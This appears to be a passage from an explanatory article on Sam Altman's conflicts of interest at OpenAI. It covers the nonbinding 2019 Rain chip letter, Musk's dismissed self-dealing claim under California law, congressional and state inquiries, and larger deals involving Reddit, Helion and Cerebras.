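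Recusal also covers only decisions that OpenAI makes. OpenAI had no decision to make when Altman introduced Rain to its investors in late 2024, months after the new policy, so recusal did not apply. He also sought money from an OpenAI investor for Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he is one of the largest investors. According to the Journal, he asked the Japanese investment company SoftBank to join Helion's funding round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. A policy would have to restrict such approaches directly, and it is not known whether OpenAI's does.

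### Warren and Trahan's questions

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats from Massachusetts, wrote to Altman on 8 August 2024. Most of their letter was about safety testing and protection for whistleblowers (Senator Warren's office, 2024), but it also named OpenAI's deals with two companies Altman partly owned, Reddit and Rain. Warren and Trahan correctly described the Rain document as a letter of intent, although they cited a news article with a headline in which OpenAI "buys" a chip.

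Warren and Trahan argued that Altman's position "on both sides of these deals" could strengthen his incentive to release products quickly, regardless of safety. The reasoning is that as OpenAI grows, it buys more from companies he partly owns, so he could profit from faster growth even though he held no direct shares in OpenAI.

Altman's investments as a whole could plausibly give him an incentive to release models early, but Rain is a weak example. Warren and Trahan put the value of his holdings at $2.8 billion or more. The roughly $1 million he invested in Rain is about 0.04 percent of that, and even if the stake had grown tenfold, it would have been under half a percent. Rain also had no chip to sell, so releasing a model a few months early would not have brought it an order. A chief executive with ordinary shares in OpenAI would have had much the same incentive. The more direct risk in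 a case like Rain's is that OpenAI picks the wrong supplier or pays too much.

Their questions about conflicts were more useful than the argument. They asked for:

- a copy of the new policy
- a list of the audit committee's investigations into Altman's conflicts, with the results
- whether anyone had required him to sell holdings or recuse himself

They wanted answers by 22 August 2024. It is unclear whether OpenAI replied, but the Journal reported 20 months later that the details of the policy were still undisclosed.

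### Musk's self-dealing claim

Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Rain to the case that November. The *Verified First Amended Complaint* mentions Rain in one sentence, in a list of Altman's business interests. The list also includes Reddit, the payment company Stripe, Helion, the AI device makers Humane and Limitless, and a planned device venture with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief.

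The complaint cited the list as evidence that Altman steered OpenAI towards companies he owned. It pointed out that OpenAI had paid for Reddit's content but had no such deal with the New York Times or the Chicago Tribune, in which Altman had no stake and which were suing OpenAI. The comparison is selective, because by then OpenAI had also licensed content from the Associated Press, the Financial Times and News Corp, and Altman is not known to have had a stake in any of them.

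The complaint called the Rain letter a "deal" in one paragraph and listed it among OpenAI's "contracts" in another. Two weeks later, *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) said that Altman had caused OpenAI "to contract with Rain AI" for $51 million of chips. None of these passages mentions that the letter was nonbinding or that OpenAI had bought nothing. The motion asked the court to stop OpenAI from doing business with any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

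The claim relied on section 5233 of the California Corporations Code, which restricts self-dealing by directors of charities. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California quoted the section's test in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A transaction is self-dealing if the charity is a party to it, at least one of the charity's directors has a material financial interest in it, and it does not qualify for any of three safe harbours.

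The law also exempts directors' pay, benefits that a director receives as part of a charitable programme, and small transactions that the interested director did not know about. None of these exemptions covers a $51 million chip order from a company whose seed round Altman had led.

There are three safe harbours, which differ in who approves the transaction. The first, described in Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law*, requires approval by the state attorney general or a court. The second requires the board to approve the transaction in advance, knowing of the director's interest and not counting that director's vote. The transaction must also be fair and for the charity's own benefit, and the charity must have been unable to get a better one with reasonable effort. The third lets a committee approve an urgent transaction under similar conditions if the full board ratifies it at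 its next meeting.

These rules are stricter than OpenAI's own bylaws, which did not always require disclosure. Whether the Rain letter qualified for a safe harbour depends on what the board knew, which is not public.

### Would a nonbinding letter count?

Two parts of the test look easy to meet. Altman was a director of the nonprofit in 2019, and his investment in Rain was probably large enough to count as a material interest.

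It is harder to show that the nonprofit was a party, because OpenAI LP may have signed the letter and section 5233 protects only the nonprofit. Musk and Zilis would have had to show that the nonprofit signed it, or that the court should treat the two entities as one. They also had to persuade the court to apply California law to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware, and argued that it applies because OpenAI operates in California.

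As with the bylaws, the biggest difficulty is whether a nonbinding letter is a "transaction". The word is broader than "contract", and the letter was worth something to Rain, but a court could reasonably decide that no transaction would take place until OpenAI ordered chips.

Even if a court had ruled in its favor, OpenAI might have recovered little. A court can order the director to hand over profits from the transaction and compensate the charity for its losses. OpenAI had no obvious loss, and Altman's profit would have been any increase in the value of his Rain shares that the letter caused. By mid-2025 those shares were probably worth little or nothing.

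Section 5233 also gives private plaintiffs only three years after a transaction to sue, unless someone has notified the attorney general of it. For a letter signed in 2019, that period ended in 2022, before Wired disclosed the letter and about two years before Musk sued. Musk would have needed an exception, perhaps on the grounds that Altman had concealed the deal. The attorney general has ten years, so California could in theory still bring a claim until 2029, if the law covers the letter.

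### How the claim ended

The court did not decide these questions because Musk and Zilis had no right to sue under section 5233. That section allows the attorney general to sue. If the attorney general is joined in the case, it also allows claims by the charity, its members, directors and officers, and anyone the attorney general has authorised.

Musk had left OpenAI in February 2018, before it signed the letter. Zilis was the only plaintiff who might have been on the board at the time, and the motion said only that discovery "may reveal" that she was. The complaint claimed that she could challenge transactions from 11 March 2019 onwards, but left her out of its account of the 2019 board.

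On 4 March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the self-dealing claim. She ruled that the dates didn't matter because neither plaintiff was still a member of OpenAI, and past membership did not entitle them to sue. They had asked the attorney general for authority to sue but had received no answer. Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether Altman had caused OpenAI to sign the letter, or whether signing it was wrong.

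In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers also called newspaper articles "classic hearsay" and gave them little weight as evidence for Musk's separate antitrust claim. Musk and Zilis cited no document for the Rain allegation, so at trial they would probably have needed the letter itself or a witness who knew how OpenAI came to sign it.

In January 2026 the judge refused to end the rest of the lawsuit without a trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. By April, four of the original 26 claims were set for trial against OpenAI, according to a court filing by the company (2026). They were unjust enrichment, fraud, constructive fraud and breach of charitable trust, and did not include the self-dealing claim.

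Three weeks before the trial, Musk stopped seeking more than $100 billion for himself and instead asked the court to make the defendants return their gains to the OpenAI nonprofit and to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board. OpenAI objected that Musk was again trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, which the court had already ruled he could not do.

Only two claims went to trial. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the court dismissed the case. The jury did not have to consider the Rain allegation, so the verdict did not clear Altman of it.

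### Larger deals

By 2026 Altman's critics had much larger deals to examine than the Rain letter. At the trial Altman testified about his interests in Helion, Stripe, Reddit and Cerebras, a maker of very large AI chips. Brockman, OpenAI's president, disclosed stakes in two startups Altman had backed and a share of Altman's family fund. If Altman recuses himself from a decision about one of those companies, Brockman may not be a disinterested replacement.

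| Company | Altman's stake | Deal with OpenAI | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | More than $1 million invested | Nonbinding letter of intent to buy chips, 2019 | $51 million | No purchase |
| Reddit | 7.6 percent in 2024 | Licence to use Reddit's content | Price undisclosed | Signed in May 2024 |
| Helion | $375 million invested in 2021 | OpenAI investment that Altman proposed | About $500 million | Still described as a proposal in May 2026 |
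| Cerebras | Early investor | Supply of computing capacity | More than $10 billion | Signed in January 2026 |

Altman gained far more from Reddit than he could have hoped to gain from Rain in 2019. Reddit's shares rose 10.5 percent when OpenAI announced the partnership. According to Senator Warren's office, that one-day rise added $69 million to the value of his stake, more than the entire $51 million order in the Rain letter. The gain was on paper, and the shares could fall again, but he could sell them much more easily than Rain's because Reddit is a public company.

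Cerebras is the closest parallel to Rain. Altman had personally invested in both chip startups, and OpenAI was a prospective customer of both. Cerebras had working hardware, which gave OpenAI a stronger business reason to sign. But the Cerebras order was about 200 times as large as Rain's, so Altman had more to gain, and proper disclosure and recusal mattered more.

Like the Rain letter, the Helion proposal would have helped Altman through the company's valuation. Helion was valued at $5.4 billion in its January 2025 funding round, and Altman's proposal valued it at roughly $35 billion. OpenAI would have received about 1.4 percent of the company for $500 million, but the price it paid would have set a new value for everyone's shares. For each 1 percent of Helion that Altman owned before the deal, his stake would have risen by about $300 million on paper. Some OpenAI employees stayed out of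 an internal chat channel about the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court.

### The House and state requests of 2026

The House Oversight Committee was mainly concerned that a nonprofit's money could inflate the value of its executives' other companies. The committee's Republican chairman, James Comer, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026, during the trial. His letter discussed Helion at length but did not mention Rain. The omission is understandable because no charitable money went to Rain under the letter of intent.

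The committee asked OpenAI for a briefing on the audit committee and for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee and OpenAI's past and present conflict policies. These would include the policy that bound Altman in 2019, so the request could still produce evidence about Rain. The deadline was 22 May 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI supplied the documents, and the committee is not known to have published any findings.

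Six Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to review the matter. No result is publicly known either. The SEC has a particular interest because OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026 at a valuation of around $850 billion. OpenAI has since delayed the listing.

If OpenAI went public, it would have to disclose some of its dealings with Altman's companies. A company going public in the United States must generally report transactions from about the previous three years that exceed $120,000 and in which a director or executive has a material interest. The 2019 letter is too old to be covered. OpenAI's purchase of Rain's patents in October 2025 might be recent enough, but OpenAI could probably leave it out if Altman's only interest was a stake of less than 10 percent in Rain.
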